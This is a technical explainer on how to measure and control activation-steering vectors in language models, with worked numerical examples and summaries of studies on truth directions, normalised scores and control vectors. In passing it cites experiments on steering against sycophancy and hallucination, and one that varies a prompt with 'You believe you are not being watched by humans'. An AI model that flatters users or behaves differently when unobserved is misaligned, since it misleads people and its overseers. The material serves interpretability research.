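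Part of the correlation may be mechanical, because a longer mean difference gives a larger push at the same multiplier, and its length also appears in the numerator of the ratio. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the numerator and denominator separately on the persona datasets, and the full ratio predicted better than either alone in most models, so length is probably not the whole explanation. Dividing the slope by the vector's length relative to the residual norm would be a more direct check. The result also concerns only the logits of multiple-choice answers, whereas *What Can We Actually Steer?* scored how strongly the model's output expressed each behaviour and found no such relationship.

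### Why real curves bend

Normalisation alone is enough to bend the curve. Take a vector added after the last layer, perpendicular to the activation. With the same simplified normalisation and relative length $c$ as before, the logit difference is

$$L(c) = \frac{L_0 + cK}{\sqrt{1+c^2}}$$

where $L_0$ is the unsteered value and $K$ is the value that the vector would give on its own. If $L_0 = 0$ and $K = 10$, a straight line would predict 5 at $c = 0.5$, 10 at $c = 1$ and 40 at $c = 4$. The formula gives 4.5, 7.1 and 9.7. The line is a fair approximation up to about half the residual norm and very poor at four times the norm.

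If the prompt already favours the target, normalisation can make the effect rise and then fall as steering strength increases. With $L_0 = K = 10$, the logit difference peaks at 14.1 when $c = 1$, then falls towards 10 as the steering vector's contribution outweighs the prompt's. On a neutral prompt, where $L_0$ is near zero, this peak disappears.

A vector inserted earlier also changes what the later layers add. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the final residual-stream vector as

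$$h + \alpha v + R(\alpha)$$

where $h$ is the activation at the steered layer and $R(\alpha)$ is the sum of the later layers' outputs. Each of these layers normalises its input, so $R(\alpha)$ stays bounded however large $\alpha$ becomes. Within that bound, it need not change in proportion to $\alpha$. An attention head might switch to a different token, for example, or a neuron might become active only when the push passes some threshold.

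At high strengths, the output breaks down. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found cases where punctuation became the most probable next token, interrupting the rise of the concept. Breakdown is also a likely reason for the return to 50% in the persona experiments and for the inverted-U curve in the audit of 17 models. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, said that many steering papers failed to measure this damage or underestimated it. It recommended measuring the damage with small versions of standard benchmarks and the change in perplexity on high-quality text. Plotting one of these measures against the same strengths helps show whether a bend in the main curve coincides with general damage.

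### Choosing the range for the fit

The slope depends heavily on which strengths go into the fit. For vector A, the three points from −0.5 to 0.5 give a slope of 2, all seven give 0.07, and the three from 0.5 to 1.5 give −4. A researcher who picks the range after seeing the curve can therefore report a strong effect, no effect or a reversed one. Keeping only the part where the curve rises guarantees a positive slope.

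A better rule for excluding points uses a measurement other than the effect itself. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) swept strengths from −1 to 1 and discarded any condition in which the model completed fewer than 80% of its tasks. This removes points because the model has stopped following instructions, whether or not they help the result. The same paper chose its layer by the gap between the largest and smallest effects in the sweep. This summary is riskier because it ignores the order of the strengths. Vector A and a vector whose effect rose steadily from −2 to 2 would both have a gap of 4.

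For the Paris vector, the researcher can set the range using the same quality limit and the same vectors for other cities that were used to choose the strength. The range runs from −s to s, where s is the largest strength at which those vectors stay within the limit in both directions. This symmetry keeps each positive strength paired with its negative when calculating the slope. The plot should still show the points outside the range, marked as excluded.

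Even within the limit, the effect may not change linearly with strength. To check, the researcher can also fit a line to the inner half of the range and compare the two slopes. If they differ much, a single slope is a poor summary, and the researcher should report the curve instead. If the range is so narrow that variation between prompts hides the effect, the researcher should conclude that the vector has no clear effect within the limit.

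### One direction, four behaviours

What a vector does can change with its strength even when the curve for one token is smooth. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector by gradient descent to steer for four tasks, including writing with negative sentiment. Each task had its own coefficient, at which the vector steered for that task alone. This contradicts Olah's second property, under which a longer vector in the same direction means more of the same concept.

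In another experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered for a different task, but their sum steered for a third, unrelated task. This contradicts the idea that adding vectors combines their effects. Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly, but argues that researchers should not rely on this. Hewitt argues that they should expect a network to respond to any intervention in complicated ways, and put their effort into strong evaluations.

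Hewitt sees no reason to call averages of activations, or directions from sparse autoencoders, more natural than these trained vectors. One could object that gradient descent searched for exactly this behaviour, whereas a difference of means comes from the model's own activations. Hewitt replies that averages of activations in high-dimensional spaces are odd objects too. Trained vectors also steer better while preserving the quality of the text. An argument that the distinction matters would need a formal definition of naturalness that excludes these counterexamples, and Hewitt allows that one may exist.

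The point about better steering is the weakest part of this reply, because a vector can be very effective without resembling anything the model produces on its own. A push could be defined as natural if activations on ordinary text extend that far along the direction. If all four of Hewitt's coefficients fell within that range, the counterexample would be hard to dismiss. If some fell far outside it, they would mostly show how the network responds to inputs it doesn't normally receive.

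Hewitt has stronger grounds for doubting that the usual vectors are any better. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested vectors from four steering methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT, using 950 concepts. If a vector encodes a concept, breaking the vector down into sparse-autoencoder features should recover the feature for that concept. The right feature ranked in the top 20 no more than 0.4% of the time, not significantly better than chance. But this test depends on sparse autoencoders identifying the right features, and Hewitt gives them no special status either.

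Neither of Hewitt's results strictly requires the logits to respond non-linearly. In the earlier table, every logit changed in a straight line, yet "Paris" was the most probable of all the tokens at a strength of 3 and "Parisian" at 6. Sums can behave the same way. Suppose three answers start out equally likely, and two vectors shift their logits as follows (the numbers are again made up):

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
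|---|---|---|---|
| First vector | +5 | −5 | +3 |
| Second vector | −5 | +5 | +3 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | +6 |

The first vector gives answer 1 a probability of 88%, the second does the same for answer 2, and their sum gives answer 3 more than 99%. A defender of the linear representation hypothesis could argue that each vector mixes two concepts, one of which has no visible effect until the vectors are added. A researcher could test this explanation against non-linear processing by plotting the logit difference between two fixed answers as the strength grows. If the linear explanation is right, the plot would be a straight line, apart from the effect of normalisation.

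On either explanation, a vector that steers for one thing at one strength may steer for something else at another. The slope for the Paris vector therefore applies only to the strengths in the fit. Listing the tokens that gained the most at each strength can reveal such a shift. If "Paris", "France" and "Seine" lead at low strengths and words about weddings lead at high ones, the vector's effect has changed, even if the logit difference between "Paris" and "Tokyo" is still rising.

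## Choosing reference points and normalising the score

A rise of 1.9 in the logit difference is hard to judge by itself, because it could be most of the effect that a real mention of Paris would have on the output, or only a small part. Researchers therefore place the steered run on a scale with two reference points. Zero is the unsteered run, and one is a natural counterfactual, which is a similar prompt that contains the concept. For "My sister has just moved to", the counterfactual might be "My sister wanted to live near the Eiffel Tower, so she has just moved to".

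### The normalised indirect effect

Marks and Tegmark used such a scale to test directions for truth. Their readout was the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE" after a statement. Let $m_F$ be its average over false statements, $m_T$ its average over true ones, and $m_F^*$ its average over false statements with the vector added. The score should be a straight-line function $s(m) = am + b$, with $s(m_F) = 0$ and $s(m_T) = 1$. These conditions give $a = 1/(m_T - m_F)$ and $b = -a\,m_F$, so the steered statements score

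$$\text{NIE} = \frac{m_F^* - m_F}{m_T - m_F}$$

This is the normalised indirect effect (NIE). It is indirect in Vig and colleagues' sense because the text stays false and only an internal activation changes. Suppose the output averages −0.6 for false statements, +0.7 for true ones and +0.5 for steered false ones. The vector has moved the output by 1.1, and the gap between false and true statements is 1.3, so the NIE is 1.1/1.3, or about 0.85.

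Subtracting the vector from true statements gives a second score, with the two classes exchanged:

$$\text{NIE}_{\text{true}\to\text{false}} = \frac{m_T^* - m_T}{m_F - m_T}$$

Adding the two scores together helps check whether the vector has just broken the model, making it give every statement the same readout $c$. In that case, the scores are $(c - m_F)/(m_T - m_F)$ and $(m_T - c)/(m_T - m_F)$, which sum to 1 for any $c$. In the example, a model that no longer favoured either answer would score 0.46 in one direction and 0.54 in the other, so a score of about a half is weak evidence on its own. A sum well above 1 rules out this kind of collapse.

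### The truth-direction experiment

Marks and Tegmark built several directions in the 2023 LLaMA-2 models. They built one from statements such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", with a true and a false version for each city. They sampled the false countries in proportion to their frequency in the true versions, so that an ending like "China" did not indicate whether a statement was true. They built other directions from comparisons of numbers, or by adding negated statements to the city data.

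They scored every direction on statements about Spanish words. Each prompt began with two labelled examples, one saying that "fruta" means "goat" (FALSE) and one that "carne" means "meat" (TRUE), followed by the test statement and the words "This statement is:". They inserted the vector at the test statement's last word and its full stop, over the range of layers they had selected by patching.

To set the length of each vector $\theta$, they required that a probe $p$ pointing in the same direction should see the average false statement turn into the average true one:

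$$p(\mu^- + \theta) = p(\mu^+)$$

For the difference of means, this gives $\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$, whose length is the distance between the class means. The logistic regression vector has that length multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it would be 23% shorter in the earlier toy example, where the angle was 39 degrees.

These are the results for LLaMA-2-13B:

| Texts used to build the direction | Difference of means, false to true | Difference of means, true to false | Logistic regression, false to true | Logistic regression, true to false |
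|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The two methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but with the city data the difference-of-means vector closed 77% of the gap and the logistic regression vector only 13%. The tilt of logistic regression probably explains much of this, but the scaling rule also made its vector shorter. Comparing the vectors at equal length, as Chen and colleagues did for tool use, would separate the two causes. In LLaMA-2-70B, the city vectors had much closer scores, 0.58 for the difference of means and 0.55 for logistic regression.

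Accuracy was a poor guide in another case too. Adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" data made the probes more accurate on the Spanish statements, but in the 13B model the difference-of-means score fell from 0.71 to 0.26.

### A direction that never saw a truth label

The last row of the table fits least well with the claim that these effects are about truth. Marks and Tegmark made that dataset by generating text freely with LLaMA-13B and ending each passage with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. The passages had no truth labels, yet the resulting vector scored 0.70, compared with 0.77 for the city vector.

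This is probably because true statements about Spanish words are also more probable as text. In that dataset, the correlation between truth and the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to a statement was 0.95. We would therefore expect almost the same NIE from a direction for plausible text as from a direction for truth, so the NIE can't be used to distinguish them. This makes 0.70 a better zero point for the claim about truth than the unsteered run. Relative to 0.70, the city vector adds 0.07 and the vector from cities and negations adds 0.15.

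The results of the opposite intervention fit the truth account better. Subtracting the likely-text vector from true statements scored only 0.54, compared with 0.90 and 0.97 for the two city vectors. In the 70B model, the likely-text vector scored higher than the city vector at turning false statements true (0.68 against 0.58), but only 0.27 at turning true statements false. Those two scores sum to 0.95, which is no more than a model that always gave the same answer would get. In the 13B model the sum is 1.24, so collapse to a single answer can't alone explain the result there.

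Marks and Tegmark had evidence that the models represent more than plausibility. Probes trained on likely text did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. But this only shows what a probe can detect, and they left open why the same direction steered so well. Negated Spanish statements would be a sharper causal test because truth and probability have a correlation of −0.89 there. If a vector still made the model treat false statements as true, plausibility would be a poor explanation. Even then, the vector might represent what people commonly believe, and Marks and Tegmark's simple statements can't distinguish that from truth.

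Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in LLaMA-2-13B with the difference of means from cities and negations, in *MURANO*, a paper presenting software for interpretability experiments. They got 0.88 for false to true and 0.98 for true to false, close to the original 0.85 and 0.97. They did not repeat the likely-text intervention, so their results confirm the measurement but don't settle what the vector represents.

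Their version also specifies the size of the push, adding the raw difference of means at two token positions in each of layers 8 to 14. Since the residual stream carries each addition forward, the total push by layer 14 is about seven times the distance between the classes, unless the layers in between counteract it. An NIE near 1 from this procedure therefore doesn't mean that a push equal to that distance would change the output as much as switching classes does.

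*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) complicates the earlier idea of a single truth direction. In its experiments, most directions specific to one domain made a Llama model more truthful, but a general direction made it less truthful.

### Scores above 1 and below 0

The NIE can exceed 1 because the counterfactual is only a reference point. In LLaMA-2-70B, several vectors scored between 1.01 and 1.03 for true to false, so steering true statements moved the model's output slightly further towards "false" than actual false statements did. A readout based on probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the highest possible NIE in the illustration is (1 + 0.6)/1.3, or about 1.23. The NIE has no such limit when the readout is a logit difference.

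Whether a normalised score of 1.3 is better than 1 depends on the purpose. For this reason, *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find the parts of a model responsible for a task, uses two measures of its ratio, one that rewards higher values and one that rewards values close to 1. Someone who wants to control a model would choose the first, but someone claiming that the vector reproduces the concept's ordinary effect would need the second.

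A negative score usually means that the vector pushed the output the wrong way, but it can also mean that the gap itself is reversed. If the model wrongly rates a true statement below its false counterpart, so that $m_T - m_F$ is −0.05, a helpful push of 0.04 scores −0.8. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) divides by the absolute value of the gap, so that the sign always shows the direction of the push. However, a score of 1 then no longer means that the output has reached the counterfactual's.

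### Small gaps

Dividing by a small gap makes a tiny effect look large. A shift of 0.04 over a gap of 0.05 gives 0.8, nearly the score in the worked example, although the shift there was over 27 times as big. Dividing by a small gap also magnifies noise. If the gap could plausibly be anything from 0.02 to 0.08, the same 0.04 shift could score anything from 0.5 to 2.

The same problem arises in medical research with the proportion mediated, the share of an exposure's total effect that passes through some intermediate variable. According to *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, this ratio is unstable in samples of fewer than 500 people and can be large even when both effects are too small to matter. In *Estimand Alignment and Implementation Sensitivity in Causal Mediation Analysis of Environmental Mixtures*, the indirect effect for one liver enzyme was −0.0033 and the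 total effect was −0.0019. Dividing the first by the second gives 174%, but the estimate from many simulated draws of the ratio was 38%, with a 95% interval from −66% to 77%.

The simplest protection is to report the shift and the gap beside the score. The score's interval should reflect uncertainty in both. The researcher can calculate it by resampling the prompts and recomputing the two averages each time. If the gap's interval includes zero, the score has no useful meaning.

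### Dividing before or after averaging

With many prompts, a researcher can divide the mean shift by the mean gap, or compute a ratio for each prompt and average the ratios. For example, if one prompt has a shift of 1.0 and a gap of 2.0, and another has a shift of 0.2 and a gap of 0.05, the first method gives 0.6/1.025, or about 0.59. The second method averages the ratios 0.5 and 4, which gives 2.25.

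The two are related. With $d_i$ the shift and $g_i$ the gap on prompt $i$,

$$\frac{\sum_i d_i}{\sum_i g_i} = \sum_i \frac{g_i}{\sum_j g_j}\cdot\frac{d_i}{g_i}$$

So the ratio of means is an average of the per-prompt ratios, weighted by each prompt's gap. Prompts on which the concept barely changes the output get little weight, which is normally what a researcher wants. Marks and Tegmark's NIE is a ratio of means.

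Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much it matters whether one averages before or after dividing. They re-examined a GPT-2 circuit, a set of components thought to carry out a task. The circuit's discoverers had disabled the rest of the model and, using a ratio of means, found that 87% of the full model's logit difference remained. Averaging the percentages for individual prompts gave substantially higher figures, and a few prompts reached tens of thousands of percent.

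Miller and colleagues took the spread as a sign that the circuit fails on many individual prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, consider it largely harmless. In their experiments, the most extreme scores came from sentences with gaps near zero, and those sentences tended to have smaller discrepancies than the rest before division by the gap. This explains the outliers well, but it may not explain the spread in the middle half of Miller and colleagues' prompts, whose scores also varied by as much as 50 percentage points.

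The same choice arises in resampling. *The effect of low childhood income on self-harm in young adulthood* divided the average effects after finding that ratios computed within each resample were unstable. Fieller's theorem, a standard method for the ratio of two uncertain means, gave very similar intervals.

### The same runs in probabilities and in logits

Multiplying the readout by a constant or adding a constant to it does not change the NIE, but converting probabilities to log-odds does, because that conversion is nonlinear. Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 2% without steering, 12% with steering, and 60% after the prompt about the Eiffel Tower. Steering raises the probability by 10 percentage points and the prompt raises it by 58, so the NIE is 0.17. In log-odds, the increases are 1.90 and 4.30, so the NIE is 0.44.

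Probability can also give a higher score than log-odds. If steering raised "Paris" to 90% and the counterfactual gave 99%, the score would be 0.91 in probability and 0.72 in log-odds. Compared with log-odds, probability gives a lower score near the floor and a higher one near the ceiling.

Rankings can also depend on the readout. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) compared circuits from two fast search methods with circuits from activation patching. On one task, the circuits from the fast methods were much less faithful when measured by logit difference, but not when measured by KL divergence. Researchers therefore still need to choose a readout in advance, even if they normalise the score.

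### Other denominators

The natural counterfactual is only one possible reference. In this made-up example, the Paris vector always raises the logit difference by 1.9, and only the denominator changes:

| Reference | Rise in logit difference | Score of the Paris vector |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that mentions the Eiffel Tower | 4.3 | 0.44 |
| Prompt that tells the model to answer "Paris" | 9.0 | 0.21 |
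| Vector built from the same kind of prompt as the test | 2.1 | 0.90 |
| Best vector of the same length found by gradient descent | 7.6 | 0.25 |

**A vector built for the test prompts.** Tan and colleagues call this ratio relative steerability. With $v_A$ and $v_B$ the vectors built from two versions of a dataset and $s$ the slope defined earlier,

$$s_{\text{rel}} = \frac{s(v_A, B)}{s(v_B, B)}$$

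where both slopes are measured on version $B$. The versions differed in an added instruction, such as "You believe you are not being watched by humans" or its opposite. Tan and colleagues gave all the vectors the same length. They dropped cases where the baseline slope was below 0.25, because the ratio would be mostly noise.

Vectors transferred somewhat better between versions on which the unsteered model behaved similarly. The correlation between relative steerability and the difference in unsteered behaviour was −0.26 for Llama-2-7b-Chat and −0.46 for Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Relative steerability measures how well a vector transfers, not how strong it is, so two weak vectors with equal slopes would score 1.

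**A prompt that asks for the concept.** Prompting is the main practical alternative to steering, and it shows what the model can do when asked. *What Can We Actually Steer?* compared the two by rating how strongly generated text showed a trait. Steering scored 90.8 on personality traits, and prompting Llama 3.1 8B scored 87.9. For imitating public figures, however, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. Steering may score lower here because the vector lacks information about the person that a prompt can elicit from the model. To turn these ratings into an NIE, one would also have to subtract the unsteered rating from both.

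When the score is normalised by a prompt's effect, the wording of the prompt determines the denominator. Telling the model to answer "Paris" tests whether it follows instructions, and almost any vector would look weak by comparison. A vector and a prompt can also produce similar outputs through different processes. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which trains steering methods to imitate prompting, found that different vectors could produce activations close to those of a prompted model.

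In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) started from prompts with scrambled worked examples, such as English words paired with the wrong Spanish translations, and used steering to try to restore the right answer. As the reference, they copied in the last token's activations from the correct prompt at the steered layer and every later one. The unembedding then receives the correct prompt's final activation, so the output must equal the correct prompt's. The score is therefore an NIE in log-probabilities, with the natural gap as its denominator.

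On 64 new prompts per model, the steering vectors had an NIE of 0.544 in a Qwen model and 0.824 in a Llama model. They were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural difference between the two prompts' activations at that layer. When Shih and colleagues shrank them to the natural length, the scores fell to 0.007 and 0.017. A high NIE therefore shows that the output has moved most of the way to its natural value, but the activation may still be very different from the natural one. Copying the correct activation at the steered layer alone scored 0.014 and −0.015. These values are too close to zero to use as the denominator, since dividing by them would have given the same vectors scores of about 39 and −55. The experiment covers one selected task and layer per model, and the natural difference may matter more at other positions.

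None of these references is an upper limit. A researcher can approximate one by using gradient descent on separate training prompts to find the vector of the same length, at the same layer, that raises the readout most. The score then compares the candidate direction's effect with roughly the largest effect a vector of that length can have. A low score is not evidence that the candidate fails to represent Paris, because the optimised vector may raise the readout without representing Paris itself. The search may also miss the best vector, which would make the candidate's score too high.

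Some scores divide by the spread of the data. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) takes a direction's effect on the correct answer's token, subtracts its effect on a random token, and divides by the residual standard deviation from fitting the effects. This puts models and datasets on a common scale, but a small, consistent effect can outscore a large, erratic one. Pres and colleagues rescaled likelihoods by a value midway between the likelihoods of the least likely matching continuation and the most likely opposing one, separately for the steered and unsteered runs. Steering therefore changes the unit as well as the measurement, so damage that scales every log-likelihood by the same factor would not show up in the score.

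The Eiffel Tower prompt gives the best main denominator for the Paris vector, because the aim is to test whether the vector has the same effect as a real cue for Paris. A prompt naming another landmark, such as the Louvre, gives a second estimate of the gap. If the two gaps differ widely, the researcher should report a range of scores instead of a single NIE.

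## Controls for whether the effect is specific to the concept

Suppose the Paris vector has an NIE of 0.44, so it closes 44% of the gap to a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. A vector with no connection to Paris might do the same, since a large enough push in almost any direction changes the output. Researchers therefore repeat the measurement with other vectors, tokens and prompts, each chosen to test a different rival explanation:

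| Control | Expected result if the vector is specific to Paris | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of the same length | Little change in the logit difference | Any push of this size has the effect |
| Vector from shuffled labels | A much smaller change | The texts and the building procedure cause the effect, whatever the labels |
| Vector for Madrid | "Madrid" rises relative to "Paris" | Any city vector has the effect |
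| Reversed vector | The logit difference falls | Disrupting the model favours "Paris" |
| Control tokens | "Tokyo" and "Madrid" do not rise | The vector favours city names in general |
| Unrelated prompts | The output barely changes | The vector changes everything the model writes |

### Random directions of the same length

To make a random-direction control, the researcher draws every coordinate from a normal distribution and rescales the result to the length of the steering vector. Srivastav did this for language vectors in Qwen 3.5-2B. With the English-to-Chinese vector, 99.4% of the generated characters were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random direction. The opposite vector cut the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 0.1%, while a random direction left it at 86.6%. The second comparison is more useful because a model could easily stop writing Chinese just because its output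 broke down, and the random direction shows that a disturbance of that size was not enough to cause this.

Random directions are a weak control, mainly because they are nearly perpendicular to any given direction. In $n$ dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.014 for the 5,120 dimensions of Qwen3-14B. A random vector therefore has almost no component along the direction for Paris, or along those for related concepts such as France, cities or travel. A vector for any of these related concepts could raise the probability of "Paris" more than a random vector does.

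Random directions also don't reflect how real activations vary, which is much more along some directions than others. Later layers may respond weakly to a push along directions that ordinary text hardly uses, so a random vector may affect the model less than a steering vector of the same length. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) therefore adjusted the strength of each control vector until it changed the model's predictions on neutral prompts as much as the real vector did, instead of matching lengths. They steered Qwen3-14B against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Random directions raised the logit difference by an average of 1.12, about 26% of the real vector's 4.23. None of the 320 random directions reached the real vector's value.

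The controls also need the same tuning as the vector under test. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), random directions rarely steered successfully at a fixed coefficient. When the coefficient could vary with the context, random directions or single neurons were competitive with learned directions on 6 of 11 tasks. Searching over layers and strengths for the Paris vector, but testing the random vectors only at its best setting, gives the Paris vector an unfair advantage.

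### Vectors from shuffled labels

A stricter control keeps the texts and the averaging but breaks the link with the concept. For each matched pair, the researcher flips a coin to decide which text counts as the Paris text:

$$v_{\text{shuf}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \epsilon_i\,(h_i^+ - h_i^-), \qquad \epsilon_i = \pm 1$$

This vector is made of differences between real activations, so it has much of the structure that a random direction lacks.

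Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, found a case where the choice of control changed the conclusion. Models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option, and then explained their answers. The experiment tested whether a direction for the suggested option was necessary for the explanation, so it was not plain steering. In all three runs of the model with the largest effect, this direction had a larger effect than a random direction matched to the geometry of the activations. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. With only the random control, that part of the effect would have counted as evidence for the concept, even though it did not depend on the correct labels.

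Eftekharizadeh also recommends checking how far each intervention moves the activations. Adding a vector moves them the same distance every time, but projecting out or replacing a coordinate moves them by an amount that depends on the coordinate's starting value. Two directions of equal length can then produce edits of very different sizes. In a fourth model, one measure did pass the scrambled-label test, but the edits differed in size, which made the result hard to interpret.

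A shuffled vector has the opposite weakness to a random one, because it can still contain much of the concept. Luo and colleagues compared 320 draws of each type at matched disruption:

| Control | Standard deviation of cosine with the real vector | 95th percentile of effect | Draws that reached the real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 2.35 | 0 |
| Random within the eight main directions of variation | 0.34 | 3.84 | 0 |
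| Shuffled labels | 0.58 | 4.12 | 4 |

The four shuffled vectors that reached the real effect had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with the real vector, so they were close copies of it. This happens because the coin flips rarely balance. If 60 of 100 pairs keep their labels and 40 swap, a fifth of the shared difference survives. The other parts of the differences mostly cancel too, so the surviving fifth can make up much of what remains. Luo and colleagues derive an approximation for the spread of the cosines:

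$$\mathrm{sd}(\cos) \approx \frac{\mathrm{rms}_i(d_i\cdot u)}{\mathrm{rms}_i(\lVert d_i\rVert)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference for pair $i$, $u$ is the direction of the mean difference, and rms is the root mean square. The number of pairs does not appear, so collecting more texts does not solve the problem. Across 21 combinations of model, layer and dataset, all from related Qwen models, the spread ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

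They argue that this overlap does not invalidate the test, but it makes a failure harder to interpret. A real vector can fail to beat its shuffled versions because its effect has little to do with the labels, or because some of the shuffled versions are nearly identical to it. Reporting the cosine similarities between the real and shuffled vectors alongside the effects helps distinguish these cases. Flipping exactly half the pairs would remove the part that all the differences share, and Luo and colleagues did this in a later experiment.

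The average effect of the shuffled vectors can also be misleading, because every shuffled vector is exactly as likely as its reverse, so strong positive and negative effects would largely cancel. In the 109 interventions by Raj, random and shuffled vectors had average effects close to zero, compared with 0.124 in probability for the real vectors. The real vector's effect has to be compared with the spread of the controls' effects.

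### Vectors for other concepts

A vector for Madrid, built with the same procedure from the same kinds of text, is a useful control because it has all the structure of a real concept direction. If it raises "Paris" relative to "Tokyo" as much as the Paris vector does, the effect comes from something the two cities share, such as being in Europe. Wu and colleagues therefore passed a concept in their audit only if the control concept's own vector reversed the effect.

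The most informative control is a vector for the most plausible alternative concept. Marks and Tegmark's likely-text direction tested the claim about truth better than a random direction could have. For a Paris vector, good controls would be vectors for France, European capitals and tourism.

The cosine between two vectors is a poor substitute for running this test. Raj steered with vectors for seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal, and measured the effect of each on the other six. Across 1,176 measurements in four models, the cosine had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the effect, or 0.04 when signs were ignored. A vector nearly perpendicular to the Paris vector could therefore still raise the probability of "Paris", so it still needs to be tested by steering.

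### The reversed vector

Subtracting the vector tests whether the effect depends on its sign. With $\Delta(\alpha)$ the change in logit difference at strength $\alpha$, the two runs give

$$\Delta_{\text{signed}} = \frac{\Delta(\alpha) - \Delta(-\alpha)}{2}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{unsigned}} = \frac{\Delta(\alpha) + \Delta(-\alpha)}{2}$$

The signed part of the effect reverses when the vector is reversed, while the unsigned part stays the same, as the effect of damage to the model might. In the sycophancy experiment by Luo and colleagues, adding the vector changed the logit difference by +4.23 and subtracting it changed it by −3.90, so the signed part is 4.07 and the unsigned part is 0.17. The average of 1.12 for random directions is probably almost all unsigned, because a random direction and its reverse are equally likely and their signed parts tend to cancel.

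Raj's hallucination vector failed a test of steering in both directions. A language model rated free-form answers for hallucination, meaning made-up content, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction. If Raj had tested only the positive direction, the vector would have seemed to increase hallucination as intended. For sycophancy, the ratings did follow the sign of the steering, at 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering.

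Reversal cannot identify the concept, however. A vector for France would probably also raise "Paris" in one direction and lower it in the other.

### Control tokens and the difference-in-differences test

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* combines the reversed vector with a control token. Its method steers at the last token of an unfinished statement, such as "The city of Riga is located in", and records the change in log-probability for the correct ending, "Latvia", and for a random ending with the same number of tokens. With $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_r$ the changes for the correct and random endings, and + and − the sign of the vector, the test computes

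$$\beta_3 = (\Delta_c^+ - \Delta_c^-) - (\Delta_r^+ - \Delta_r^-)$$

Economists call this a difference in differences. The first bracket is the effect of the vector's sign on the correct ending, and the second is the same effect on an ending that should not respond. Rearranging the terms gives $\beta_3$ as the logit difference with the vector added minus the logit difference with it subtracted, which is twice the signed part defined above.

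Here is the calculation for three invented vectors, with "Tokyo" in place of the random ending. The first two are the Paris-specific vector and the general city vector from the running example:

| Vector | "Paris", added | "Paris", subtracted | "Tokyo", added | "Tokyo", subtracted | $\beta_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to Paris | +1.79 | −1.88 | −0.11 | +0.02 | 3.8 |
| Cities in general | +1.79 | −1.98 | +1.70 | −1.89 | 0.2 |
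| Disruptive | +1.00 | +1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the Paris vector, the brackets are 3.67 and −0.13, so $\beta_3$ is 3.8. The city vector has a larger effect on "Paris", 3.77, but subtracting the effect on "Tokyo" removes nearly all of it. The disruptive vector raises "Paris" whichever way it points, so its first bracket is zero.

The paper ran this test on directions from four methods, in 16 models and on three datasets, which makes 48 combinations. It divided the absolute value of $\beta_3$ by the residual standard deviation and pooled the results. At the larger of two strengths, they were:

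| Method for finding the truth direction | Pooled effect | Combinations with a significant $\beta_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.155 | 24 of 48 |
| Support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier | 0.334 | 34 of 48 |
| Separate directions for truth and for negation | 0.411 | 40 of 48 |
| The paper's own method, which also learns which tokens to read | 0.439 | 41 of 48 |

At a third of this strength, the difference of means had a significant effect in only 7 combinations, and the paper's own method had one in 33. This ranking is surprising because the difference of means did well against probes in the experiments by Marks and Tegmark and by Chen and colleagues. It may be because the paper set each strength in standard deviations of the probe's own score, which does not ensure that the vectors from different methods push the activations equally far.

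The test also uses the absolute value, so a direction that makes the correct answer less likely counts as much as one that makes it more likely, and noise alone gives a positive pooled effect. A random ending is also a weak control, because a vector that favoured every country name would raise the probability of "Latvia" more than that of a random word and so pass the test. For a claim about Paris, the control tokens should include close competitors such as "Madrid" and "Rome" as well as "Tokyo".

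### Side effects on other prompts

A vector can pass all these tests on neutral prompts and still disturb the model elsewhere. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) measured both the intended effect and the disturbance for facts about membership, such as which country a city is in. For a prompt like "Paris is part of", they subtracted a vector for France and added one for Germany. They counted a success if "Germany" became more probable than "France", and called the success rate "causality".

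To measure side effects, they applied the same edit to a prompt about a third concept (for instance, one about a city in Japan). They used only prompts that the model answered correctly without steering, and counted how often the answer became wrong. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Source of the vectors | Causality | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's method | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SVM | 0.35 | 0.19 |
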